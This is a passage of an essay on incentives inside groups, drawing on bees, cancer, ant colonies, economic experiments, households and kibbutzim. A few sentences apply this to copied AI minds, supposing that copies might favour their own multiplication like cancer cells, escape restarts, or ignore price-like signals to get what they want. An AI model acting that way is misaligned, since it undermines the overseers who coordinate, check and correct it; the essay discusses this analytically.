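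Some insects get around these controls. In other stingless bees, a few larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens, and these sometimes head colonies. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen. Payoffs still differ between members of these groups.

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, showed that policing can remove the incentive to act selfishly, as well as suppress selfish acts. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly die does better by working than by laying. If workers therefore lay few eggs, there is little to punish, and the colony looks as if its members share a goal.

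This supports Hanson's view that enforcement can achieve much of what shared values would. But Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve. A group may therefore need close common interests to form, but need them less once it can police its members.

A worker bee can have an "incentive" to lay eggs without wanting descendants. Much of the difference between species comes from selection over many generations, but individual bees also respond within their own lifetimes to conditions that change what laying would achieve. Workers start laying, for example, when their colony has no queen.

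### Cancer among near-identical cells

All the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and are genetically almost identical, so their relatedness is close to 1, the value at which the formula for laying workers predicts no conflict. Most cells do give up any chance of lasting descendants, and many die when the body no longer needs them. Cancer cells, however, keep dividing even though this harms the body.

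Biologists usually explain cancer as natural selection among the cells of one body. A mutation lets a cell divide when it should have stopped, its descendants inherit the mutation, and those that acquire further helpful mutations spread faster. Selection favours the cells that multiply fastest over the next few divisions, even if the tumour eventually kills the body it depends on.

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, put more emphasis on communication. Neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, and in their theory the resulting pattern of voltages sets the shape that the tissue builds. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a leg, its cells rebuild it and then stop. A cell cut off from its neighbours' signals loses access to the pattern and goes back to feeding, moving and dividing, as its single-celled ancestors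 did. Lyons and colleagues write that cancer cells are no more selfish than normal ones but have "smaller selves".

Both accounts can be partly true, since a mutation may cut the cell off. But they have different implications for incentives. If a tumour's cells are merely out of contact, restoring the signals should make them behave normally again, just as copy 18 would stop translating the forged letters once it learned about the forgery. If selection has produced cells that don't respond to the signals, sending more will do little.

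Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical interventions prevented or reversed tumours, and others in which physical barriers between cells promoted tumours without an earlier genetic change. Levin co-wrote some of this work. The experiments suggest that lost contact between cells contributes to at least some cancers, though a treatment that slowed cell division could also shrink a tumour. Drug resistance in tumours is strong evidence that selection matters too.

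Cancer shows that a group can start without internal conflict and develop it through copying errors. Hanson has a similar worry, that values would drift apart in a large system. Shulman's remedy of restarting copies from a saved state resembles the way animals reproduce. Each new animal starts from a single cell, so it doesn't inherit mutations that arose in its parents' skin or liver, but it also starts without anything its parents learned.

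### Do cells use something like prices?

Lyons and Levin (2024) extend the comparison to whole economies in *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities*. They use "cognitive glue" to mean whatever coordinates many separate parts so that together they can solve problems none could solve alone. They argue that the price system is the cognitive glue of an economy, and that any other cognitive glue must solve the same kind of problem in broadly the same way.

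Suppose a shopper's bread goes mouldy and she buys another loaf. Her purchase pushes the price up slightly, other shoppers buy a little less, and bakers have a reason to bake more. None of them knows about the mouldy loaf, but they all respond to her problem. In the 2026 preprint, Lyons and colleagues argue that cells do something similar when they pass on signals of stress. A cell that receives such a signal can't tell the signal from its own stress, so it acts to relieve the stress.

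They then compare cancer to an externality, a cost that an agent imposes on others without their agreement. A factory's owners may not know that its smoke harms the neighbours, or may have no reason to prevent the harm, because no price reflects what clean air is worth to the neighbours. A cancer cell is similarly cut off from the signals that would make it respond to the rest of the body.

Lyons and colleagues also think that economists have never managed to define externalities. In their example, Alice's noisy parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, Bob pays her perhaps $15 to stop, and the externality disappears. If the amounts are reversed, he puts up with the noise, which standard theory counts as his choice. They argue that bargaining costs don't change this, because Bob weighs them like any other cost. They propose to define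 an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its "cognitive light cone", the range of goals it can actively pursue.

The definition seems to fit harms that nobody can foresee or control better than it fits familiar ones. If bargaining with Alice would cost Bob $12, he may reasonably decide to lie awake instead, although both would gain from a deal if bargaining were free. Economists call this an externality because Alice has no reason to take his $20 into account, whether or not Bob can understand or influence the noise.

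It is unclear whether the comparison between prices and cell signals is a testable claim or only an analogy. In *Prices as Cognitive glue*, Lyons calls the idea that all collective intelligences follow the same economic principles a hypothesis that he "cannot prove". An analogy can still be useful if it leads to predictions, and Phelps and Russell give two examples from other parts of biology. If fruit is a plant's payment to animals for spreading its seeds, plants should offer more sugar per seed where fruit-eating animals are scarcer. Female baboons groom mothers in return for a chance to handle their infants, and a mother receives less grooming for access to her infant when the group has more similar infants.

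A comparable test for cells would check whether glucose has the same shadow price in every tissue, meaning that the last unit each tissue receives contributes about the same to the body's survival. This should be true if a common signal divides glucose among tissues as efficiently as a price would. Researchers could also send a false signal of shortage and measure whether cells with less need for glucose cut back more. The signal would not be working like a price if moving glucose from one tissue to another helped the body a great deal, or if every tissue cut back equally whatever its needs.

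The general claim that every cognitive glue must work broadly like prices is probably wrong. The two translators with a torn page coordinated through one yes-or-no message, and honeybees stop workers from reproducing by killing the workers' eggs. If "broadly" covers these cases too, the claim means little more than that parts must somehow respond to each other.

The comparison also fails for members that have nothing to offer. Lyons and colleagues describe equilibrium as a state in which no member is content until all are, because stress spreads through the group. A market can settle while someone who can't afford bread goes hungry, because a person without money doesn't push up the price of bread. In that respect, cells that share stress are more like members with a shared goal than like traders.

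Lyons and colleagues conclude that people should align AI with human interests by connecting it to systems such as prices, instead of trying to give it the right values. Their own example of cancer suggests a difficulty, because cancer cells stop responding to the signals that coordinate them, and an AI could likewise ignore prices if it found a way to get what it wanted without paying.

### Ant colonies as decision-makers

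Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities and have to choose a new home when the old one breaks. All the ants in a colony need a good nest, so they probably have little conflict over the choice. The problem is closer to those studied in team theory, because each scout knows about only a few of the sites.

A common test of consistency adds a decoy, an option that nobody should want. Suppose ants that like darkness and narrow entrances can choose between nest A, which is dark but has a wide entrance, and nest B, which is brighter but has a narrow one. If 60 of 100 colonies choose A and 40 choose B, adding a nest C that resembles B but is worse should not make B more popular. Under a stricter rule, if ten colonies choose C, the other 90 should still split three to two, with 54 for A and 36 for B. People and many other animals break such rules because a decoy makes the option it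 resembles look better by comparison.

Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, gave whole colonies a choice of this kind. They expected decoys to change the colonies' preferences, but found that they did not. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared colonies with isolated ants. The isolated ants' preference between two nests depended on which unattractive decoy they had seen, whereas the colonies chose consistently.

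Ann and Ben shopped consistently alone but inconsistently as a couple. The ants show the reverse, choosing more consistently as a colony than alone, because of how the colony picks a nest site. A scout that likes a site goes home and leads another ant to it, and the second ant may then recruit a third. Better sites gain support faster, and once enough ants have gathered at one, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. Most scouts see only one or two sites, so they have little chance to make misleading comparisons.

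This also protects colonies from choosing badly when they have many options. Science News reported that when researchers offered four good nests and four poor ones, lone ants chose a good one half the time, no better than chance, while whole colonies still chose well.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, looked for the same difference in how long decisions took. A lone ant should take longer to decide when it compares two nests than when it considers only one. A colony whose scouts recruit separately should be quicker with two, because the first nest to get enough support wins. For example, if the good nest alone takes 60 or 120 minutes to win, and the poor nest alone takes 90 or 150, each with equal probability, a race between them takes 82.5 minutes on average, compared with 90 for the good nest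 alone and 120 for the poor one. The poor nest wins only when it takes 90 minutes and the good nest takes 120, so its average time when it wins is 90 minutes.

The experiment broadly matched both predictions. Lone ants took longer when they had two nests to choose from instead of one, while colonies took less time. Colonies that chose the poor nest did so faster than colonies offered only that nest. Individuals and colonies chose the poor nest at similar rates, 16% and 18%, so the colonies gained speed here without clearly gaining accuracy.

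Colonies can also do worse than their members. Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and their co-authors (2013) varied the difference in quality between two nests in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*. Colonies chose better than lone ants when the difference was small, but worse when it was large. On the easiest choices, lone ants picked the darker, better nest 90% of the time and colonies at most 80%, according to Yong (2013) in *Madness of Crowds*. If several scouts find the worse nest first, they can recruit enough ants for the colony to choose it before any scout recruits for the better one. A lone ant is less prone to this error because it usually visits both nests.

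Consistency may also depend on how strongly members follow each other. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups in which each member that commits to an option makes others more likely to join. They found that the best strength for this effect depends on the number of options, so a group that chooses well between two can choose badly among three, or the reverse. In their account, ants avoid the problem because leading nestmates one at a time is a weak form of recruitment. Slime moulds' feeding tubes, by contrast, grow rapidly towards whatever food they have started to exploit, and slime moulds do change their preferences when researchers add another option.

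These experiments support treating a colony as one agent when it chooses a nest. They also show that the colony responds to the quality of the available sites, which is relevant to how incentives affect groups. The comparison with lone ants is less informative than it looks, because worker ants rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to do so. The experiments also can't show whether colonies would choose as well if some scouts gained more than others from a particular nest.

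### Did farming turn people into something like ants?

The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall argue that humans went through a similar change when they began to farm, roughly 10,000 years ago. They think agriculture pushed people towards the "ultrasocial" life of some ants and termites, which grow fungus for food and live in large colonies with a detailed division of labour. Farming produced surpluses that supported specialists and larger populations, and groups that produced more could expand at the expense of others. In Gowdy and Krall's account, the needs of the expanding economy increasingly shaped people's lives, and many people became less healthy and less free even as their societies grew.

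Critics disputed almost every part of this. Some replied that farming helped individuals leave more descendants, so benefits to the group weren't needed to explain it. Others thought people cooperate on a large scale because they can choose partners and trade with them, or that kinship held farming societies together. Several objected that humans keep far more autonomy than ants, and that the comparison leaves out class and deliberate coercion.

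The last objection matters most for incentives within groups. Suppose a landlord takes half of a labourer's harvest. The labourer still hopes to raise children of his own, and he may hide grain, run away or join a revolt, so the landlord has to spend part of the surplus on guards or better terms. Competition between farming societies could make them grow in the way Gowdy and Krall describe while leaving many such conflicts inside them. The thesis is more convincing as an account of the incentives acting on human groups than as evidence that people came to share a goal.

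### What natural selection could not try

Natural selection built all of these groups except the human ones by favouring whatever left more descendants. It could make members' interests overlap through relatedness, but it could not give every member of a colony a chosen goal. An engineer who copied a mind that valued only the translation of an archive would create a group with no close counterpart in nature. Its members would have no reason to reproduce for themselves, as worker insects do when they lay their own eggs, and genetic relatedness would not apply to them.

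Biologists also see mainly the groups that lasted. Colonies that controlled conflict badly would often have died out, so the success of today's bees does not show how hard it was to evolve effective control. Egg-killing may be common partly because insects could evolve it in small steps, while a better arrangement requiring many changes at once might never have appeared. A designer could try such an arrangement without going through the small steps.

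How far the evidence from biology applies to copied minds therefore depends on how people produce the copies. If an owner let copies change as they worked and gave more hardware to those that copied themselves most, selection would favour copies that put their own multiplication first, much as it favours cancer cells. Shulman's restarts would stop such changes from accumulating, as long as no copy escaped.

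Even if a designer could give the copies a common goal, policing would have the advantage that it doesn't require checking their goals. To trust the copies without supervision, the designer would have to check that they had the goal and that it had not changed over time. Honeybees can keep workers from reproducing without knowing their motives, because they only have to recognise the workers' eggs.

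## Laboratory experiments on human groups

An experimenter can pay every member of a group the same amount, but can't breed people for a shared goal or copy them from one mind. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, call a group unitary if it has to reach a joint decision and its members have no conflict of interest over the payoffs. Three students who split their winnings equally are an example. Equal pay removes their most obvious reason to work against each other, but they don't quite have a shared goal, because each may also want to seem clever or generous.

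According to standard game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such a group should behave exactly like one person. Both would work out which choice benefits them most and make it. People deciding alone often don't do this, so economists and psychologists have had groups and individuals play the same games to see whose choices come closer to the theory.

### Do groups follow economic theory more closely?

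In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer a penny and the responder would accept it. In practice, individuals offer about 40% on average, and responders often reject offers below 30%.

Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, compared individuals with groups of three. In each of two experiments, ten individuals and ten groups made proposals. The groups could talk for up to ten minutes and divided three times as much money, so each member had as much at stake as an individual. In the first experiment, individuals asked for 51.4% of the money on average and groups for 60.8%. In the second, sealed envelopes hid the offers from the experimenters who delivered them, and individuals asked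 for 56.4% and groups for 66.6%.

Groups might ask for more because they are more aggressive, or because discussion helps them see that the responder has little reason to refuse. Bornstein and Yaniv reasoned that aggressive groups would also reject more offers. But groups rejected only one offer in twenty, the same as individuals. Groups also accepted all three 80–20 splits from other groups, while the only individual who received such an offer rejected it. Twenty offers to groups and twenty to individuals are too few to say much about responders. The difference between proposers is clearer, although even groups offered about a third of the money or more, when a responder who cared only about money should have accepted a penny.

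Groups may have a bigger advantage in games that require some reasoning. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, Cooper and Kagel (2004) had individuals and pairs play a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. The monopolist has either high or low costs and chooses one of seven levels of output. The other firm sees the output but not the costs, and profits from entering only if the costs are high. A monopolist that ignores the other firm does best with an output of 2 if its costs are high and 4 if they are low. But a high-cost monopolist may keep the other firm out by producing 4 to look like a low-cost one. Most players began by ignoring the other firm.

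Cooper and Kagel's pairs learned to play strategically faster than individuals, but this might only be because two people have two chances to think of the strategy. If 30% of individuals would think of it alone, then 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of pairs would include someone who did. Psychologists call this benchmark "truth wins". Groups working on logic puzzles usually fall short of it, but Cooper and Kagel's pairs met or beat it in two of three versions of the game.

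Pairs also coped better than individuals when the payoffs changed and the old strategy stopped working. Individuals who had played the old game then did worse than beginners, while experienced pairs did better. The pairs' recorded messages suggest that the crucial step was seeing the game from the other firm's point of view.

Faster learning also explains the results of the guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to, say, two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all reason this way, the best guess is 22, and repeating the argument eventually leads to 0. Kugler and colleagues report that groups and individuals guess about equally well in the first round, but groups move towards 0 faster in later rounds.

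Discussion can also correct errors of logic. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) gives the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares strongly about social justice. In early research, 85% of individuals thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Groups of two or three made this mistake less often.

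Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude from experiments like these that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues agree about most games. But their review and the list of studies that Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, add to their article also contain exceptions:

| Game | What the players do | How groups differed from individuals |
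|---|---|---|
| Trust game | A sender passes money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return | Receivers returned less. Senders passed less in one experiment and about the same in another |
| Centipede game | Two players take turns to stop or pass while the pot grows, and a player who passes loses out if the other then stops | They stopped earlier |
| Dictator game | One player divides a sum and the other has no say | Groups of three gave almost 40% less, but groups of two gave about the same |
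| Gift-exchange game | An employer sets a wage, and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to make | Employers paid less when members communicated by computer. Workers made more effort when members talked face to face |
| Common-value auction | Bidders compete for an item that is worth the same to all of them, without knowing its value | They overbid about as much, or more |
| Asset market | Traders buy and sell an invented asset | Pairs produced smaller price bubbles |

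When researchers call groups more "rational", they can mean that groups understand a game better or that they care more about their own money. In the guessing game, both help a player win. In the trust game, both players gain if the sender passes $10, which becomes $30, and the receiver returns $15. But if both players are groups and see that the receiver has no reason to return anything, the sender may keep the $10, leaving the receiver with nothing.

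Groups are also worse than individuals at some tasks. Kugler and colleagues describe a hiring experiment in which a decoy candidate swayed groups more than individuals. Sasaki and Pratt found the opposite in ants. This may be because everyone on a hiring panel can make the same misleading comparison, while most ant scouts cannot. In another experiment, groups were more willing than individuals to put more money into a failing project.

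### Why groups compete more

The prisoner's dilemma lets researchers measure how two sides treat each other when each can gain at the other's expense. For players with equal power, *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used a version in which each side earns 60 credits if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one side competes, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Whatever the other side does, a side that competes earns 20 credits more than if it had cooperated, and the other side earns 40 less.

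Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in mixed-motive games like these and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when group members decided jointly, when the players could communicate freely and when their interests conflicted more sharply. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent cooperated unconditionally. This suggests that groups pay attention to what competition will earn them, since a side that competes against a reciprocating opponent soon gets 40 credits a round instead of 60.

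Psychologists have proposed that groups compete out of fear that the other side will, or greed for the extra credits. To separate these motives, some researchers have varied the size of each side. Facing a larger group should increase fear, while belonging to one should increase greed. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* reports that three people facing three others competed most and one person facing one other competed least, with the uneven pairings in between. This would suggest that both motives matter. But two other studies that Kugler and colleagues review found that the type of opponent made no difference.

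Other games separate fear from greed more directly. In the stag hunt, both sides do best by cooperating, so only fear is a reason to compete. In the game of chicken, mutual competition is the worst result for both, so fear is a reason to give way and only greed is a reason to compete. Kugler and two colleagues found that groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, and that the gap was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. The dictator game also points to greed, because groups of three gave less than individuals even though the recipient had no way to hurt them.

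Groups could be greedier because their members encourage each other, or because each member can hide behind a joint decision. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested whether anonymity is responsible. They had 236 female students play the prisoner's dilemma after talking with their opponents over video for a minute. Some played as individuals and others as members of three-person groups. Half the individuals and half the groups expected to discuss their choices afterwards with the two people on their own side of the room, while the rest expected their choices to stay private.

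Group members competed 50% of the time when they expected this discussion and 26% when they didn't. Individuals competed 14% of the time when they expected it and 17% when they didn't. If anonymity made groups competitive, expecting the discussion should have made them compete less, not more. Among those who expected a discussion, 55% of group members thought their own side wanted them to compete, compared with 14% of individuals.

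Personal greed also explains this result poorly. The experimenters told group members they would share their earnings equally, so a member who competed could expect to keep only a third of the extra money. Disapproval from their own group seems to have mattered more. Such disapproval works a little like worker policing in bees, because it gives each member a private reason to do what the others want.

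Wildschut and Insko's experiment is the most recent replication. With 398 students, it was larger than all but one of the 48 experiments in the 2003 analysis. Groups competed 74% of the time and individuals 63%. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 24, so it would be weak evidence without the earlier experiments. The gap did not vary significantly with whether the two sides had equal power, but powerful players, whether groups or individuals, competed more than weak ones (80% against 65%). In questionnaires, competition was most closely linked to a wish to earn more than the other side.

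The students in this experiment never talked to their supposed teammates. The experimenters told them they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority, but recorded each student's choice separately. Discussion may help groups understand a game, but believing that they are choosing for a group is evidently enough to make people more competitive.

### Asking what "we" should do

People who identify with a group may also reason differently about its other members. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden described team reasoning, in which members ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", work out the best combination of choices for the group, and then do their own part.

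Suppose two colleagues must each go to the library or the café without talking first. They earn $10 each if they meet in the library, $5 each if they meet in the café and nothing if they miss each other. Each does best by going wherever the other goes, so asking "What should I do?" doesn't tell either of them which place to choose. Altruism doesn't solve the problem, because if each colleague cares about their combined earnings, the payoffs become $20, $10 and nothing, and the best choice still depends on what the other does. Team reasoners choose the library because meeting there is best for both of them.

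Team reasoning would therefore be useful even to agents with a shared goal. But two identical copies of an agent can't use it to decide which of them should repair a torn page, because both ways of dividing the work are equally good.

In 2008 the psychologists Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose looked for team reasoning in games where it conflicts with individual self-interest. Each game had a single equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone, but another combination was better for the pair. Most players chose their part of that better combination, in both lifelike stories and abstract games.

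Such choices can also have other causes. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and the table shows what a player earns:

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two self-interested players who think the game through will both choose B and earn 6 each. Neither will choose C, because A always pays more, and without C, B pays more than A. Two team reasoners would choose A and earn 8 each. But someone who expects the other player to choose at random would also choose A, which earns 6.7 on average against 5.7 for B. An altruist would too, because A always gives the pair a higher total. A researcher who sees only that people choose A therefore can't tell which of them reasoned as a team.

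The evidence that group identity changes behaviour is stronger. In 2007, Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found that people became more competitive when the experimenters made their group membership more noticeable, according to Kugler and colleagues. Matthias Sutter later compared people who invested on behalf of their group with groups that decided together. Charness and Sutter report that he found no significant difference, which again suggests that group identity can change behaviour without discussion.

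These experiments are mostly about decisions made for a group or against outsiders. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef studied cooperation between members, using a game in which each member could help her group at a cost to herself. The group played alone in one version and competed with a second group in the other. Members had the same incentive to let others do the work in both versions, but they cooperated much more when they had a rival, as if competition had made them give more weight to each other's gains. So incentives on a group can weaken the effect of incentives within it.

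### When each member knows something different

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in 1985 on groups whose members know different things. In a hidden profile task, the facts all members know favour one option, while the facts each member knows alone, taken together, show that another is better. Members can find the better option only by pooling their facts.

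*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges must choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All the judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. But each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, and no two judges know the same ones. Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses in A but three strengths and two weaknesses in B, and prefers B, the worse candidate.

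Groups usually fail at this task, even though it should be easier than the torn page. The judges can talk as much as they like, whereas messages in the torn page case took valuable machine time. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to make the best decision than groups whose members all had all the facts.

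Part of the reason is that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. Suppose each judge independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A given weakness of A, which all three judges know, will then come up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, while a given strength, which only one judge knows, will come up with probability 40%. On average, the discussion will cover 2.4 of A's six strengths and 2.4 of its three weaknesses, and 2.4 of B's three strengths and 2.4 of its six weaknesses. The candidates therefore sound about equally good, and even judges with no selfish motive have no reason to abandon their initial preference for B.

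Adding members can make this worse. With eight judges, somebody will almost certainly mention each of A's weaknesses, but a strength that only one judge knows is no more likely to come up than before. This fits the finding that larger groups talk longer and spend a greater share of that time on facts everyone already knows.

Even sharing all their information would not always lead groups to the right choice, because people judge new facts partly by whether they support what they already think. Someone who prefers option B may dismiss a newly mentioned strength of option A as unimportant. In experiments that separated this effect from problems of discussion, researchers estimated that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after hearing everything relevant.

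Incentives within the group may also play a part. Kugler and colleagues note that people think group members are more competent when those members mention facts that others already know. A judge who wants to impress her colleagues therefore has a reason to repeat B's strengths, even if all the judges would benefit equally from hiring A. An experimenter could test how much this matters by keeping the facts the same and comparing judges who expect their colleagues to rate them with judges who don't.

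### Students, small stakes and short-lived groups

Many of these experiments used students from one university, often mostly or entirely of one sex. Bornstein and Yaniv recruited only men, while 324 of Wildschut and Insko's 398 students were women. Researchers have found that groups are more competitive than individuals in Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, but it is less clear whether the gap would be the same size among experienced managers or diplomats.

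The stakes were also small. Two individuals in Bornstein and Yaniv's first experiment had about $17 to divide, so a responder who refused a fifth of it gave up about $3.40. People might be less willing to reject an unfair offer if it cost them a month's pay. Groups and individuals could then respond more alike, and both might offer less as proposers.

Many of the games lasted a single round. Wildschut and Insko point out that players do better over many rounds if they move from competition to cooperation, and that a weak player can then punish a strong one. The smaller gap against reciprocating opponents suggests that groups would also become less competitive over many rounds. A firm that deals with the same supplier for years may therefore behave less like a laboratory group than a firm that makes a single purchase does.

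The most serious limitation for studying incentives within groups is that members had little to do. Moral hazard requires effort that people would rather avoid, but Bornstein and Yaniv's groups only had to agree on a number after a few minutes' talk. A student who let the other two work out the offer would have earned the same as they did but saved almost no effort.

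## Field evidence: households, communes and firms

Members of a family, a commune or a firm can save themselves a lot of effort by leaving work to others, and they may live with the results for decades. But researchers can't randomly assign people to such groups. People choose whom to marry, where to live and which jobs to take, so a hard-working commune may have attracted people who already worked hard. The most informative field studies use events that changed what members stood to gain without changing who belonged to the group.

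### Does a family spend money as one person would?

Economists often use the unitary model, which treats a household as a single shopper with one set of preferences and one budget. Samuelson justified it in 1956 by supposing that family members agree on what they want, while Becker supposed that one member decides for everyone. Family members share a goal only in Samuelson's version, but both versions predict that the family's purchases depend only on the couple's total income. Moving £10 from the husband to the wife should not change what the family buys.

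A change in British policy helped test whether a family's spending depends on which parent receives the money. Until the late 1970s, much of the state's support for children was a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. The government replaced it with a cash benefit for the mother. In 1997 the economists Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported that, around the time of the switch, families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Later research found no similar shift among couples without children, so a general change in fashion or prices is an unlikely cause. This is a better test than comparing families in which wives earn more or less, because a wife with a job may need different clothes and more childcare regardless of anyone's preferences.

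The parents had not chosen who would receive the money, which removes the most obvious selection problem. But the reform also turned a barely visible tax reduction into a payment labelled as for children. The label might lead parents to spend more on children, whoever received the money, though it is harder to see why it would lead them to spend more on women's clothes.

These parents evidently did not rank outcomes in the same way, so each had something to gain from controlling more of the family's income. That supports the claim that incentives remain within the group, but it doesn't mean that the family wasted anything. In the "collective" model of the French economist Pierre-André Chiappori, a couple acts as if it were maximising

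u_w + μu_h,

where u_w and u_h are the wife's and husband's utilities and μ is the weight of his wishes relative to hers. Paying the benefit to her lowers μ and changes what they buy. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, which means that no other arrangement would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

### Men's and women's plots in Burkina Faso

In *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1995) looked for waste among families in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives farm separate plots. A family with two identical plots of the same crop harvests most if it farms both equally hard, whoever controls them. If another hour of weeding would add more on the wife's plot than on the husband's, the family could harvest more by moving an hour of weeding from his plot to hers.

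Survey workers visited 150 households in six villages about every ten days for three growing seasons. Udry used their data to compare plots on which members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year. Yields on women's plots were lower by more than 30% of the average yield. Women's plots also received over 650 fewer hours of men's labour per hectare and less of children's, and nearly all the manure went to men's plots.

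Udry estimated that households could have raised their output of the crops in question by about 6% by spreading the same labour and manure more evenly across their plots. Because of diminishing returns, a big gap in yields can mean only a small loss of output. Suppose two equal plots each yield √h bags of millet from h hours of work, and a family spends 64 hours on the husband's plot and 36 on the wife's. His plot yields 8 bags and hers yields 6, which is 25% less. An even split of the hours would yield 14.14 bags in total instead of 14, so the family loses only about 1%.

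Udry adjusted for each plot's size, soil, slope and location, because women might have had worse land. The gap was no smaller on plots within 100 metres of the home, where the walk could hardly matter, and he found no clear evidence that men and women used different techniques. Household heads also got better yields than other men in the household, who were mostly their sons, so the differences were not only between men and women.

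Both spouses could have gained if the husband had farmed some of his wife's land and compensated her, but they did not make this deal. Each cared more about the harvest from their own plots, and in Udry's view a wife's land secured her share of what the marriage produced. The villages also had almost no market for renting land, and the husband had no financial asset to offer her that would yield the same income.

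Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, found a similar gap in a 2014 survey, but they doubt that it shows waste. They applied the same method to 1,481 people who each owned several plots. After the usual adjustments, the plot that a farmer happened to list last yielded about 9% less than the farmer's other plots. Farmers have no reason to neglect one of their own plots in favor of another, so the plots presumably differed in ways that the survey missed. Men's and women's plots may also differ in such ways. In Ghana, for example, other researchers found that women more often farmed communal land. They risked losing this land if they let it rest, so its soil was less fertile.

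This check weakens Udry's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A gap of 9% is a third of the 27% that Rangel and Thomas found between men's and women's plots of the same kind. Hidden differences in land could explain the rest, but nobody has shown that they do. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) also rejected efficiency in both nuclear and extended families, but in nuclear families, plots that one person farmed yielded nearly as much as those the family farmed together. Kazianga and Wahhaj used Udry's approach, so the same doubt applies to their results.

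Rangel and Thomas prefer to test efficiency by looking at what families buy. If a couple is efficient and its total spending is held fixed, owning land can affect its purchases only by changing μ, the balance of power between the spouses. Suppose an extra hectare in the wife's name raises spending on clothing by 6 and lowers spending on transport by 2. If an extra hectare in the husband's name lowers spending on clothing by 3, it must raise spending on transport by 1, because both changes work through μ.

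Couples with no other adults in the household passed this test, but larger households, including those with several wives, failed it. These households passed another test, based on how spending responds to prices, once Rangel and Thomas allowed for up to three decision-makers. However, each extra decision-maker makes the model more flexible and so harder to reject. These tests don't settle the dispute about the plots, because a family could produce too little and still divide its harvest efficiently. Like the British evidence, the results contradict the unitary model, because who owned the land affected what families bought.

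Even on Udry's figures, families allocated scarce labour and manure better than their villages did. He estimated that moving these between households in the same village would have raised output by 13%, more than twice the gain from moving them within households. Affection may explain part of the difference, but relatives also share a granary and know each other's fields.

### Who left the kibbutz

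A kibbutz is an Israeli commune. The first was founded in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with 120,000 members. Most of the founders of the early kibbutzim were young socialists from Eastern Europe, who hoped to raise people to care more about the group than about themselves. Traditionally, members pooled everything they earned and took equal shares, so in a kibbutz of 400, a member who earned another 400 shekels gained one.

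Economists would expect members of a group that shares income equally to shirk, the most able to leave for better pay, and the least able to apply to join. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, asks how kibbutzim survived for so long despite these problems, and suggests that equal sharing was partly a form of insurance. The founders were young, had similar prospects and had come to a country where malaria could keep half the workforce in bed. None of them knew who would turn out to be skilled or sickly, so even selfish founders might have agreed to share, but equal sharing is harder to sustain once members find out.

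Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn 12 outside and the other half 6, and each would bring in the same amount working inside. If the kibbutz also owns factories and land that bring in 3 per member, it can pay everyone 12 and nobody gains by leaving. If these assets bring in only 1 per member, equal shares come to 10 and the higher earners leave. They can't take their share of the assets with them, so each member who stays gets 6 from work and 2 from the assets, or 8. The kibbutz could instead keep the higher earners by paying them 12, which would also leave 8 for each of the others. Commonly owned wealth thus lets a group share equally without losing its higher earners, and the less of it there is, the more unequal pay must be to keep them.

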